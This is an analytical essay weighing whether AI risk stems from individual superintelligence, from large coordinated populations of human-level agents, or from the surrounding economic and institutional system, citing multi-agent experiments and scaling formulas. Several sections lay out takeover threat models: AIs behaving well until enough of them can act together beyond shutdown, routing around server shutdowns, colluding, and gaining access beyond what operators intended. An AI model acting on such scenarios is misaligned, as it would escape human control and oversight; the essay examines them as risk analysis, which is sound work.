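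This is good evidence that people of ordinary ability can achieve extraordinary things together, but weaker evidence that copies of one AI model could. Human knowledge grew over thousands of years among people who differed from one another and so tried different things. A hundred million instances of one model might all try the same few things. One of Evans and colleagues' own examples also complicates their argument. They note that primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups, so better brains contributed too.

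### General intelligence in the group and not in its members

Each of Karnofsky's copies is about as capable as a person. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do any task people routinely do, might first appear as a group of agents, none of which is an AGI on its own. They call this patchwork AGI.

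Their example is a report on a company's finances. A lead agent asks one agent to search for market news and company filings, another to extract the figures from the filings, and a third to run code to analyse the trends. The lead agent then writes the summary. The group can do financial analysis, although no member can do it alone. With enough agents and enough different skills, the same method might cover everything people do.

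Tomašev and colleagues expect economics to favour a patchwork of specialised agents. The best model is needlessly expensive for most jobs, so businesses buy cheaper specialised agents, and common communication standards allow agents to find and hire one another. People might be part of the patchwork too, doing physical work or narrow expert tasks while the agents set the objectives. General intelligence would then belong to a whole economy of agents, without any company having set out to build it.

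That would make its arrival easy to miss. The group's abilities might accumulate gradually, or they might jump when somebody introduced a better way of assigning tasks. *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026) models the second possibility mathematically, with agents that settle into different roles. An operator could push such a group across a threshold by improving only task routing, communication rules and channel reliability. Since no agent would have changed, tests of individual agents would not detect the difference. Tomašev and colleagues would instead look for groups that routinely solve problems across a wide range of fields that none of their members can solve alone.

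The financial report is a limited example because each step is one that some member of the group can do. It shows that a patchwork can combine its members' abilities, but not that it can take a step beyond all of them. Combining abilities also helps only if the members differ. A thousand copies of one model have the same knowledge as one copy, unless different tools or further training set them apart.

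Karnofsky's copies work well together because they are alike, whereas the patchwork depends on differences among its members. Current evidence favours Karnofsky's version. Genewein and colleagues observe that specialisation among today's agents is often superficial, and that groups of agents often gain efficiency from working in parallel instead. The patchwork hypothesis also predicts that a group of narrower models will become general before any single model does. If a single model becomes general first, the hypothesis will have been wrong, even if groups matter a great deal afterwards.

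Coordination may depend on how capable each agent is. In the role-differentiation model, more capable agents can sustain more distinct roles, while "crude agents sustain a coder and a reviewer, not an organization". If that holds outside the model, coordination can improve only so far unless the agents also become more capable.

Evans and colleagues find something like a group even inside a single model. The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B produced internal debates in which different perspectives questioned and corrected one another. When the researchers prompted and amplified these debates, they found that the debates accounted for the models' advantage on hard problems. Training that rewarded only correct answers also made the debates more common. Evans and colleagues conclude that robust reasoning is social even within one mind. The result can equally support the opposite side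 of this dispute, since one model can get the benefit of a debate on its own.

Their essay predicts that billions of people will interact with hundreds of billions of agents, and eventually trillions. They think the idea of a single godlike mind is almost certainly wrong, and worry that it leads to policies against a technology that may never exist.

The network scientist Petter Holme, in *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, replies that groups can make people stupider as well as cleverer. He takes diminishing returns in academic science as a sign that collective intelligence doesn't scale well. The two effects may now roughly cancel out, in which case agents trained on human knowledge would get stuck at about our level. He thinks nobody yet knows whether they do, and that researchers should stop arguing from analogies with human society, because AI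 agents may soon stop resembling people.

Holme's doubts are a strong objection to the prediction that a large enough society of agents will become superintelligent, but a weaker one to Karnofsky's argument, which only requires AIs to match human organisations, and these suffer from collective stupidity too. The warning about analogies still applies to both, because Karnofsky compares AIs to companies, armies and revolutions.

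### Danger before superintelligence

In this threat model, AIs become dangerous before any single system is superhuman. People put human-level AIs to work throughout the economy because it is profitable. The AIs mostly behave well while their numbers and responsibilities grow, and people keep using them despite occasional incidents. Then enough of them act together when people can no longer shut them down.

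For this to happen, the AIs would need the skills of good remote workers, enough hardware to run in very large numbers, and aims that were compatible with one another and opposed to ours. They would also need some protection from shutdown. Karnofsky admits that people could make things harder for the AIs by switching off servers, but he expects a large population of them to find a way around this. He is less sure about the details than about the general danger.

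He compares the timing to a revolution. A discontented population mostly avoids isolated, hopeless attacks, then quickly starts fighting once it sees a chance to succeed together. On this account, there would probably be warning signs, but they might not leave enough time to act. An evaluator who tested each model for superhuman ability would correctly find none.

Karnofsky thinks that spreading AIs among many companies and governments, so that none can dominate, would help against a single rogue system but not against AIs that all side with one another. In that case, the outcome would depend on the total number and resources of AIs compared with those of people. This argument assumes that AIs from rival developers would cooperate, though they have less obvious reason to do so than copies of one model.

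Running only a few AIs would not remove the danger either. As long as the world is full of powerful computers, one AI that gained access to enough of them could become many. Karnofsky, borrowing a phrase from the researcher Carl Shulman, describes this as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks." A rule limiting how many agents run at once would therefore have to cover the hardware that new ones could run on.

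### A million average minds and one genius

The main objection is that a million average minds don't add up to one genius. This is true for some problems. Genewein and colleagues give the example of NP-hard problems, where adding computing power is known to be ineffective. If a puzzle's search time doubles with every extra piece, a workforce a million times larger can handle only about twenty more pieces in the same time, because twenty doublings multiply the work by about a million. One clever person who noticed a good shortcut would contribute more than the whole workforce.

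On other problems, numbers can substitute for brilliance to some extent. If each attempt has one chance in 100,000 of success, there is about a 95% chance that at least one of 300,000 independent attempts will succeed, though somebody must be able to recognise the right answer. Attempts by copies of one model are not independent, and if all the copies miss the same idea, more attempts don't help.

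Karnofsky replies that AIs may not need to be geniuses to defeat people. Human conquerors have generally defeated people just as intelligent as themselves. Each of the AIs he describes might have skills like those of unusually well-paid people, such as scientists, software engineers and quantitative traders. They would use these skills to earn money, recruit human allies, do research and build equipment, all of which people already do. He asks readers to imagine a huge and fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet who were trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. He thinks we should worry about them even if none of them was an Einstein.

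But those conquerors usually had better weapons or organisation, and in this contest people would begin with nearly all the weapons. The AIs would have to make up the difference with labour, so the amount they have matters. Genewein and colleagues set a demanding standard for superintelligence. The system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. Thirty thousand experts would put in 300,000 years of work over the decade, and Karnofsky's 300 million copies would put in the same amount in about nine hours.

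The AI systems would not finish a decade of research by the evening, because they would have to wait for experiments, as MIRI's nation of scientists would, and for earlier steps to finish. But over a year, a tenth of the experts' time, they would have a thousand times as much labour as the experts. Even if they wasted 99% of it, they would have ten times as much. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to argue that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running much faster than a person, would not amount to superintelligence.

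"Human-level" also understates what the members could do. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AI that matches an ordinary person on most tasks to be superhuman at many of them, because current models already are. A crowd of average minds is therefore useful as a minimum case, but nobody is likely to build one. In the crowd that developers would actually build, a lack of genius would protect people only if the contest depended on a problem that neither the members' strongest skills nor an enormous amount of competent work could solve.

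## The case that the surrounding system matters more than either

The arguments from intelligence and from numbers are both about whether AIs whose aims conflict with ours could win. Other researchers think the danger depends mainly on how AIs affect one another, what people connect them to and how much authority people give them. On this view, AIs could together cause harm that none of them intended, as traders can when they crash a market. Even a very intelligent AI would also need access to the outside world to do harm, just as a clever prisoner still needs a way out of the cell.

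### Harm that nobody plans

AIs can do damage together even if none of them has a harmful aim. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, based on whether the agents share a goal and whether people want them to cooperate.

In miscoordination, agents share a goal but choose incompatible ways of reaching it. Hammond and colleagues deliberately set up such a conflict between two versions of GPT-3.5, a model that is now very old. They trained one on American driving rules, which require drivers to pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other on Indian rules, which require them to pull over to the left. Each rule is sound on its own, but when the two models shared a road, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training.

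Conflict arises between agents whose goals differ but overlap. Hammond and colleagues define it broadly as any outcome that could have been better for one agent without being worse for another. Their example is GovSim, a 2024 test of 15 language models in which agents share a resource, such as the fish in a lake. Even the most advanced model kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of runs.

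Collusion is cooperation that people don't want. Many German petrol stations adopted price-setting algorithms from 2017. In markets with two competitors, adoption raised profit margins by 28%, apparently because the algorithms had learned not to undercut each other.

Miscoordination and conflict come from too little coordination, while collusion comes from too much. AIs that coordinated very well would therefore be less likely to block an ambulance or empty a lake, but they might be more likely to fix prices. Greater intelligence would also have mixed effects. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as AIs get better at communicating and reasoning about each other. Conflict and collusion could get worse, because they come from the agents' goals, and more capable agents pursue their goals more effectively.

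Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors that can lead to these failures:

- information asymmetries, where one agent knows something that another doesn't, which can lead to deception or a breakdown in bargaining;
- network effects, where a small change in one agent or connection alters the behaviour of the whole group;
- selection pressures, where training or competition favours agents with undesirable habits;
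- destabilising dynamics, where agents keep adjusting to each other, as two simple pricing programs did on Amazon in 2011 until both were asking $24 million for a biology textbook;
- problems of commitment and trust, where agents cannot make believable promises, or make threats that they cannot take back;
- emergent agency, where a group acquires abilities or goals that none of its members has;
- multi-agent security, where a network of agents creates new weaknesses and one breach can lead to others.

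Emergent agency resembles the patchwork AGI that Tomašev and colleagues describe, so it supports the case for coordination at least as much as this one. Most of the other factors would matter even if no group of agents ever acted as a unit.

These examples are far less severe than a takeover, and Hammond and colleagues chose them partly because they are concrete and modest in scale. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, consider larger harms, including a blackout caused by a mistake in an electricity grid that AI agents help to run. They stress that a system can behave badly even when each of its parts behaves well. Suppose a million households each have an agent that charges the car at the cheapest hour. If all of them pick the same hour and each car draws seven kilowatts, demand jumps by seven gigawatts, roughly the output of seven large nuclear reactors,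 even though every agent has done what its owner wanted. But such a blackout would normally end within hours or days, so a complete argument for catastrophe would have to explain why people couldn't recover.

### The fishing boats

Bariach and Law argue that good behaviour may not last even where most agents start with it. They imagine a hundred fishing boats leaving harbour, whose captains are told by radio to turn back because someone has sighted whales. Ninety captains obey, some because they care about whales and others because they fear a fine. The other ten carry on and return with a full catch, while the ninety have nothing to sell, so fewer captains may turn back next time.

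The number of reckless boats can grow even if no captain becomes more reckless. Suppose the owners of the ten boats that ignore warnings earn enough to double their fleet every season, while the owners of the other ninety earn just enough to stay in business. After four seasons, 160 boats ignore warnings and 90 heed them. Boats take months to build, but an operator can copy a profitable agent almost instantly, so the same shift could happen much faster among AIs.

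Bariach and Law write that agents have no "social fabric" yet, meaning the norms, reputations and laws that give people reasons for restraint. They compare this to the state of nature in the work of the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, whose remedy was to place people under a sovereign instead of trying to make each of them better. The comparison exaggerates how lawless the agents' world is, since agents have owners, whom courts can fine. But Hammond and colleagues note that the law on who is liable for harm an agent causes is still underdeveloped.

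The story supports only part of what Bariach and Law conclude. They claim that a group of aligned agents may not be aligned as a whole, and that no real environment will contain only aligned agents. The boats illustrate the second claim, because ten captains were willing to ignore the warning from the start. The shared lake better illustrates the first, because an agent can serve its owner faithfully and still help to overfish the lake if its owner's interests differ from the neighbours'. Agents that cared equally about everyone affected would have less reason to overfish, but they could still get in each other's way, as the two drivers show.

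### Capability and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the word "intelligence" confuses the discussion. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* proposes replacing it with two concepts, capability and power (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). Capability is what a system can do when given a task. Power is the ability to change one's environment, and they consider it the property that determines AI's effects on the world.

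The guide to "AI as Normal Technology", published on the website of the same name, describes a long causal chain between advances in AI capability and their effects on society. Developers build a model and then turn it into a useful product. People then have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws have to adapt. Each stage limits how quickly these effects can arrive, and a better model doesn't necessarily remove the later limits. Air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the enormous costs of not modernising it are obvious.

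Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many limits on the power of AI systems "are (and should be) external to those systems", so an AI couldn't remove them by improving its own design. Their argument doesn't assume that AI will stop improving. They also think people can control AIs without first aligning them and without any scientific breakthroughs. The words "and should be" weaken the argument somewhat, because if people have to choose to keep the limits in place, the limits are only as reliable as that choice.

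Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, in which AI quickly becomes superintelligent, has criticised the essay, including its prediction that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Persuasion is especially important because a sufficiently persuasive AI could talk people into giving it whatever power it lacked. Alexander replies that human evolution had no reason to produce the best possible forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that human ability depends on tools as well as biology, and that those tools now include AI.

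Their answer is plausible for a government that has good AI advisers and consults them. It is less reassuring about individuals who don't realise they need advice. In any case, an AI may not need to persuade people to act against their interests if it can offer them a profitable service.

### What turns intelligence into power

Sienicki and Sienicki divide power into more parts. Their failure-mode analysis traces possible routes to catastrophe and the barriers along each, and in it they discuss four things besides intelligence that affect what an AI can do.

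Agency is how a deployed system selects and carries out actions. It depends on both the model and the software around it, since the same model can answer one question or, given tools and memory, work for weeks. Resources include computing power, money, data and help from people. Authority is permission to make decisions on behalf of a person or organisation. An AI with little authority may still strongly influence someone who has more. Coordination covers both deliberate cooperation among AIs and their connections to markets, organisations and infrastructure.

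Sienicki and Sienicki combine these in a schematic expression:

effective power = F(capability, autonomy, resources, authority, coordination; environment)

They deliberately leave F unspecified. Unlike the earlier rough expression for useful work, which multiplies its factors, F doesn't have to be zero whenever one factor is zero. For example, a model that can only produce text can't act by itself, but a minister who follows its bad advice could do enormous harm. Increasing a factor doesn't always increase risk, since better coordination can also strengthen oversight.

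For this reason, Sienicki and Sienicki treat the four as "possible contributors to risk, rather than conditions that every pathway must satisfy". If they are right, there is no general answer to which factor is the main driver, because an AI that plots, a careless ministry and a fragile power grid are dangerous for different reasons. This seems true, but nobody can use the expression to decide which factor to worry about first without knowing more about F or about how likely each pathway is.

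Sienicki and Sienicki argue that limited systems in important positions can cause serious harm, but they acknowledge that this doesn't show such systems could cause an existential catastrophe. To show that, someone would have to describe a route to a permanent outcome and explain why the remaining people and institutions could not recover.

### The genius without a society

Katja Grace, who wrote the AI Impacts counterarguments, attributes humans' success relative to other animals mainly to knowledge that people share and accumulate, as Henrich does. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in twenty-first-century America. Alice might spend all day getting a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's power comes from the society around him, including the people who came before him and the systems that let him trade with strangers.

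Grace argues that an AI as clever as a person, or somewhat cleverer, would not automatically be powerful. What people get from society depends on having a job, money, legal rights and an audience, and people could withhold all of these from AIs. An AI's owner would probably sell its work and keep the proceeds, so even a brilliant AI might accumulate nothing of its own.

Intelligence seems to bring only modest advantages even among people, most of whom have rights and wages. Grace cites an estimate that people with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, and notes that Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world. One might object that people are too similar for this to tell us much about superintelligence. Grace replies that people can differ greatly in performance. In chess, for example, the gap between the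 best and worst players may be about as large as the gap between an amateur and someone who moves at random. This only partly answers the objection, because skill at chess is much narrower than the strategic ability an AI would need to gain power.

Grace's best example is the Manhattan Project, which took a hundred thousand people several years even with the help of the famously brilliant mathematician John von Neumann. She concludes that we shouldn't expect an AI somewhat smarter than one person to outdo what a hundred thousand people can make together.

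That weakens the case that the danger is a single brilliant AI, but it strengthens the case that the danger is large numbers of them, since a hundred thousand engineer-level AIs would match the Manhattan Project's workforce. Grace accepts much of this, writing that whether AIs could take over probably depends on their total cognitive labour. She guesses that they would be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating. She also allows for an exception that favours intelligence. If the best mathematicians can solve only problems up to a certain difficulty, an AI that solves a harder one has surpassed all of humanity at that task, even if it is only slightly better than the best individual.

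Her point about access applies to large groups too. The Manhattan Project relied on the American government's money, land and legal authority, and a hundred thousand equally able people without them would not have built the bomb.

Grace also notes that the usual argument for AI risk seems to imply that corporations pose a similar risk. They pursue goals somewhat different from ours, seek power and do things no individual could. They cause real problems, but few people expect them to end the world, possibly because corporations are made of people, who can restrain them to some extent.

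### Handing over control

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues think that if corporations, governments and cultures stopped needing people, humanity could permanently lose control of its future without any AI plotting against it or any sudden jump in AI ability.

The argument begins with two reasons large social systems serve people reasonably well today. People steer them on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on human work and thought, which creates an incentive to keep people healthy, educated and fairly content. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. The US economy largely consists of people making things for other people. Workers have received about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%.

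If AIs did most of this work better or more cheaply, wages would shrink, and so would the spending that guides what firms produce. Competition would push firms in this direction even if their managers disliked it. A firm that has people check every decision is slower than a rival that doesn't, and it may go out of business. This resembles the case of the ninety fishing boats, except that all the AIs could be perfectly obedient. People and firms might also stop investing in skills they expected AI to replace, which would make replacement come sooner.

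Governments have needed taxpayers, soldiers and educated workers, which has given them reasons to provide schools and extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues cite South Korea and Taiwan, where the need to invest in education and the rule of law helped turn autocracies into democracies within two generations. A state that lived on taxes from AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Ideologies that ruined their followers have tended to die out with them, but AIs could keep such an ideology going regardless of what it did to people.

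These changes reinforce one another. Voters might try to protect human jobs, but companies that profit from automation could spend some of that money on influencing policy and public opinion. In the milder outcome, people stay comfortable but no longer decide how society develops. In the worse one, AI businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many cannot afford to live.

Gradual disempowerment doesn't require AIs to have a hostile plan or to cooperate with each other against people. But they do need to be better or cheaper than people at almost everything, including making decisions, which requires a great deal of general intelligence.

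Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account includes feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows them down. Past societies argued over new technologies, organised against them and changed how people used them. People also act on their expectations, as when depositors who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Fear of being replaced could likewise set off a political fight well before AI could replace most people. Jedlička thinks some of the most serious disruption may come from such reactions to the expected arrival of advanced AI, and not only from the technology itself.

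Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect competitors to displace those who resist. Past successes may also be a poor guide, because resistance has often worked when the powerful needed the people resisting. A strike stops a factory only if the owner can't run it without the strikers. People would have to act while their work was still needed, when they might feel little urgency. In a simplified economic model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first as automation spreads, then collapse before it is complete. Jedlička is probably right that a backlash would come, but it is much less certain that it would come early enough.

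### Could AIs get access for themselves?

People who stress intelligence or coordination can reply that AIs could acquire access that nobody meant to give them. Joseph Carlsmith sets out the classic argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). Money, computing power and freedom of action are useful for almost any goal, so a capable AI with the wrong objectives may have reason to seek them. Carlsmith considers whether some deployed systems would do so on a large scale, causing perhaps more than a trillion dollars of damage, and whether this would grow until nearly all of humanity had permanently lost power. In 2022 he thought there was a "disturbingly substantive" chance of something like this. If capable AIs can obtain power, the distinction between capability and power holds only at first.

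Sienicki and Sienicki concede that operators may expand a system's role, that some deployments may let an AI obtain further resources, and that a system may be technically able to reach more than it has permission to use. Its initial restrictions are therefore incomplete evidence about later ones. But they add that this doesn't mean every capable AI must seek power.

A larger group of agents is also more likely to include some with too much access. Suppose operators give one agent in every ten thousand far more access than they intended. A group of a hundred thousand then includes about ten such agents, and if its members act for one another, the whole group benefits from those ten mistakes, even if no member is especially clever.

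The reply is most convincing for things that an AI can use directly, such as computing power, information and money. Command of an army or ownership of a mine depends on other people continuing to recognise it, so stealing a password would not be enough to gain it. An AI that wanted such authority would need human allies or a long time. Grace knows of no reason to think that an advantage in intelligence must eventually outweigh people's head start in money, allies and trust. A large enough advantage might, but how large depends on how easily people and institutions give way.

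The physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) doubts that so much should depend on whether an AI gets out of control. He argues that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence would confer, together with lower barriers to making dangerous technologies. An AI could supply ideas to people who already have the laboratories, money and legal standing to act on them. This challenges Narayanan and Kapoor's position, because limits on what an AI may do by itself would not necessarily restrain its user.

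Gradual disempowerment would make it easier for AIs to gain access, because people would already have given them much of it. Karnofsky's argument was weakest where it had the first human-level AIs facing people who owned nearly everything. After decades of ordinary commerce, AIs might be running the factories, managing the money and advising the ministries. If they had or developed harmful aims, they would not need a brilliant plan to get into those positions. People might still have the legal right to remove them, but Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an organisation can keep the authority to shut a system down yet lose any workable way to operate without it.

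## How much more can many agents do than one?

A large group of AIs with all the access it wanted might still meet a problem that none of its members could solve alone. The intelligence and coordination views first disagree about whether the group would then be stuck, because the coordination view requires that more agents can make up for limited individual ability at least some of the time. Two simple formulas show roughly when they can, and experiments published since late 2025 show how far real agents fall short of what the formulas predict.

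### Many attempts at one problem

An operator with many agents can set them all the same problem and keep any correct answer. If one run solves the problem with chance p, then n independent runs solve it at least once with chance

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

because (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that every run fails. Suppose p is 0.1%. One run is nearly hopeless, but a thousand runs have about a 63% chance of at least one success, and five thousand have more than 99%. Now suppose p is 0.00001%, or one in ten million. Ten thousand runs then have only about a 0.1% chance, and the operator would need ten million runs to get back to 63%.

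When p is small, the result depends almost entirely on n × p, so running ten times as many copies helps as much as using a model that is ten times as likely to succeed. More copies can therefore make up for a weaker model, but the number needed can be very large. If a better model raised p from one in ten million to one in a thousand, matching it with the weaker model would take ten thousand times as many copies. If p is zero, no number of runs is enough.

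Because copies of one model are not independent, the formula can greatly overestimate how many problems they solve. Suppose a model succeeds on 0.1% of its runs, averaged over many problems, because it has a 1% chance on one problem in ten and no chance on the rest. A thousand runs on each problem would then solve about 10% of the problems instead of the 63% given by the formula, and a million runs would solve no more.

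Real agents do cluster in this way. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which 18 of 30 agents, started at the same time, gave their branch of a software project the same name. In another test, agents could build anything they thought impressive, and over half chose one of two kinds of program. Those with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could have warned each other. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different backgrounds and will run on different companies' models, but still less than people would.

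Repeated attempts are much better suited to mathematics, and to finding flaws in software, than to the political parts of a takeover. In mathematics, one success among thousands of failures is easy to recognise because a computer can check a proof. Nobody can check beforehand which of a thousand plans for winning over a government would work, and a group that tried them one after another would give itself away.

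### Work that has to happen in order

Agents can also divide a project among themselves. If they can split a share f of the work n ways, and have to do the rest in sequence, they finish faster than one agent by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and the blog post *Why Adding More AI Agents Makes Your Team Slower* applies it to AI. If f is 95%, 10,000 agents finish about 20 times as fast as one. A hundred agents finish about 17 times as fast, so the other 9,900 add very little. A project that takes one agent a hundred days includes five days of sequential work. Adding agents can't shorten those five days, but using a faster or cleverer agent might.

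The speedup is very sensitive to f, the share of the work that agents can split. If f were 99.9%, 10,000 agents would be about 900 times as fast as one. The value of a huge group thus depends on whether f is closer to 95% or 99.9%, which is hard to estimate before anyone has done the project. A good planner may also raise f by finding a way to divide work that looked sequential.

*Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) simulates this in more detail. Each task is a network of steps, and an agent can start a step only when the steps it builds on are complete. Whenever an existing agent runs out of ready steps, a coordinator assigns a new agent to one. The longest chain of dependent steps sets the minimum time. If a task has a thousand one-hour steps and the longest chain has fifty, one agent needs a thousand hours and a million agents still need fifty.

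Chai measures success both by the share of steps finished and by the value of the best step finished. A group could do very well on the first measure but only slightly better than one agent on the second if the most valuable steps lay at the end of long chains, where extra agents can only wait.

Amdahl's law is optimistic in one respect, because it leaves out how agents can interfere with each other. Forty-five agents form 990 pairs that might need to consult each other, and 10,000 form nearly 50 million. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), groups of agents built web applications, and token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose in larger groups. NTT Research's *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?* reports results for groups of 4 to 128 agents on one synthetic task, where performance peaked at 16 agents and then declined. NTT Research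 stresses that this number is specific to the task, the model and the way the agents communicated. When Anthropic had agents share a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate, they flooded it with requests. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

*Import AI 475* (Clark, 2026) summarises a post in which the philosopher Toby Ord estimates how much efficiency is usually lost when many agents share the work. A swarm of four agents needed about twice as many tokens as one agent to do equally well, but because the four worked in parallel, they could in theory finish in half the time. Ten times as many agents achieved what one agent would with three to five times as many tokens. If that ratio held through four tenfold increases, 10,000 agents would achieve what one agent would with 81 to 625 times as many tokens, which is far less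 than 10,000 times but still a large gain. Ord had hoped for a worse ratio, because it would have made it less likely that AIs could rapidly improve AI.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks the returns could rise as developers learn to make agents coordinate productively. He cites the Hugging Face attack, in which agents working together did something they could not do alone.

### Splitting a fixed budget

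The broadest controlled comparison so far comes from Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In one kind of team, the members worked separately and a final step simply put their answers together. In the others, they debated with each other, reported to a lead agent, or did both. The results ranged from a large gain to a disastrous loss:

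| Task | Best team, compared with one agent | Worst team, compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | +9% | −35% |
| Common office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Operating a computer by typed commands | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

These are relative changes. In financial analysis, the average score rose from about 35% for single agents to 63% for teams with a lead agent. The work divides well because several agents can research different sides of a company at once, while a single agent has to research them one at a time and tends not to go deep enough into any.

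The Minecraft tasks can't be usefully divided among agents. To make a wall, an agent looks up the recipe, puts the blocks in place and crafts the wall, which takes three turns. Teams with a lead agent assigned the recipe to one member, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, but only the third member's work was necessary. Single agents succeeded about 57% of the time, and the teams between 17% and 35%.

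Kim and colleagues gave teams and single agents the same total budget, so each member of a team had fewer turns. This makes the comparison fair, but it only tests splitting a fixed budget among several agents, whereas Karnofsky's argument is about adding more agents, each with a full budget. The losses in Minecraft also look more like bad management than a limit on what groups can do, since a sensible coordinator would have given the whole job to one agent and matched the single agent's result.

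Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to do worse than single agents once the single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. If so, teams should become less useful on any given task as models improve, though they could still help on harder tasks. But this effect is hard to separate from that of divisibility, because the Minecraft tasks were both sequential and relatively easy for single agents, while the financial tasks were both divisible and hard. Their statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in performance, although it correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of the configurations they had held back to test it.

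Kim and colleagues estimate that mistakes multiplied 17-fold in teams whose members worked separately, but only about fourfold in teams with a lead agent that could catch them. These figures measure the extra computing work that coordination failures caused. Teams failed tasks at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the rate of single agents.

The newest models in the study, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now more than a year old, so the percentages are probably out of date. But the reason extra workers don't help build a Minecraft wall doesn't depend on the model.

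### Forty-five agents and a forum

Anthropic's August 2026 experiment is closer to what people who worry about swarms have in mind. In it, 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. The agents ran Claude Mythos Preview, then one of the company's strongest models. They had the same instructions, could post on a shared forum, and reviewed each other's findings. A separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. For comparison, Anthropic had other agents search independently and assigned each one a part of the code.

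The swarm found 266 flaws and the independent agents found 21, but the swarm also ran for longer, using 27 million tokens to their 6.5 million. A fairer comparison is the number of flaws found per million tokens, which was about ten for the swarm and about three for the independent agents. Cooperation therefore appears to have tripled the agents' productivity.

Much of that advantage disappears when the two methods are compared on the same code. Anthropic had confined the independent agents to each project's core directories, where flaws may be harder to find, while the swarm could search anywhere. Roughly half of the 266 flaws the swarm found were outside the core. Counting only flaws in the core, the swarm found about five per million tokens, compared with about three for the independent agents. Anthropic calls the two methods comparable on this basis. The remaining gap might be real, but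 one group found only 21 flaws, which is too few to tell.

So the swarm did better mainly because it could choose where to look. The swarm still deserves some credit, because choosing where to look is part of the job and its members shared what they learned about it. They also built their own tools and came to specialise in particular types of flaw. But Anthropic did not test independent agents that were free to search the whole code. Those agents might have found the easy places too, so the experiment can't show how much the forum contributed.

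Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, and Anthropic describes the methods as largely complementary. The overlap was small mainly because, again, the searches covered different ground. The independent agents could not have found the hundred or more flaws outside the core, and inside it they searched where Anthropic sent them while the swarm followed its own leads. But the independent agents found only 21 flaws in total, so the swarm found more than half of them and missed only nine.

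The swarm kept finding flaws at a roughly constant rate. That fits the coordination view, since a group that finds ten flaws per million tokens can find ten thousand in a billion if there are that many to find. But the agents' model also mattered a great deal. A swarm running Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, found only 41 flaws in the same projects. The two swarms may have used different numbers of tokens, but the difference between models was at least as large as any that Anthropic could attribute to cooperation.

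Searching for flaws tolerates individual failures unusually well, because an agent that misses a flaw doesn't spoil the others' work. Anthropic also had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a computer game together over 12 hours. Larger groups combined a smaller share of their members' contributions. Whatever instructions Anthropic gave, the games were bad, with confusing controls and the wrong speed for human players. Anthropic still predicts that specialised, coordinated groups will come to dominate uncoordinated searches.

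### Speed or intelligence?

Naam thinks extra agents add speed more than ability. He bases this on experiments with groups of agents, where the gains on harder problems often shrink very quickly as agents are added and may stop altogether. He compares the measured gains with those assumed in models that predict an intelligence explosion, scaling each curve so that the gain from one to ten agents equals one. At a hundred agents, the measured gains are already well below the assumed ones. Extrapolated to a billion agents, they are orders of magnitude smaller, but nobody has tested anywhere near that many, so the extrapolation could easily be wrong.

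Naam also cites internal OpenAI figures showing that token use per researcher rose 124-fold while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. At that rate, ten times the AI activity would yield only about 25% more experiments, far less than the three- to fivefold gain that Ord estimates from adding ten times as many agents. The comparison is rough because experiments require chips and time as well as ideas, so OpenAI may have run short of something other than AI labour. The experiments may also have become larger or better chosen. Still, the figures support Naam's general point that a large amount of activity can produce a modest amount of useful work.

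Naam and Ord may disagree less than it appears from their numbers, because they measure different things. Suppose each further level of difficulty makes a run ten times less likely to succeed. By the first formula, ten times as many independent agents are then worth one extra level, and a million agents are worth six. Adding agents therefore brings large gains if we count solved problems of a fixed difficulty, but the returns diminish about as steeply as Naam says if we count levels of difficulty. Whether six levels is a lot depends on how much harder the decisive problem is than the ones a single agent can solve, and nobody has a scale for measuring that.

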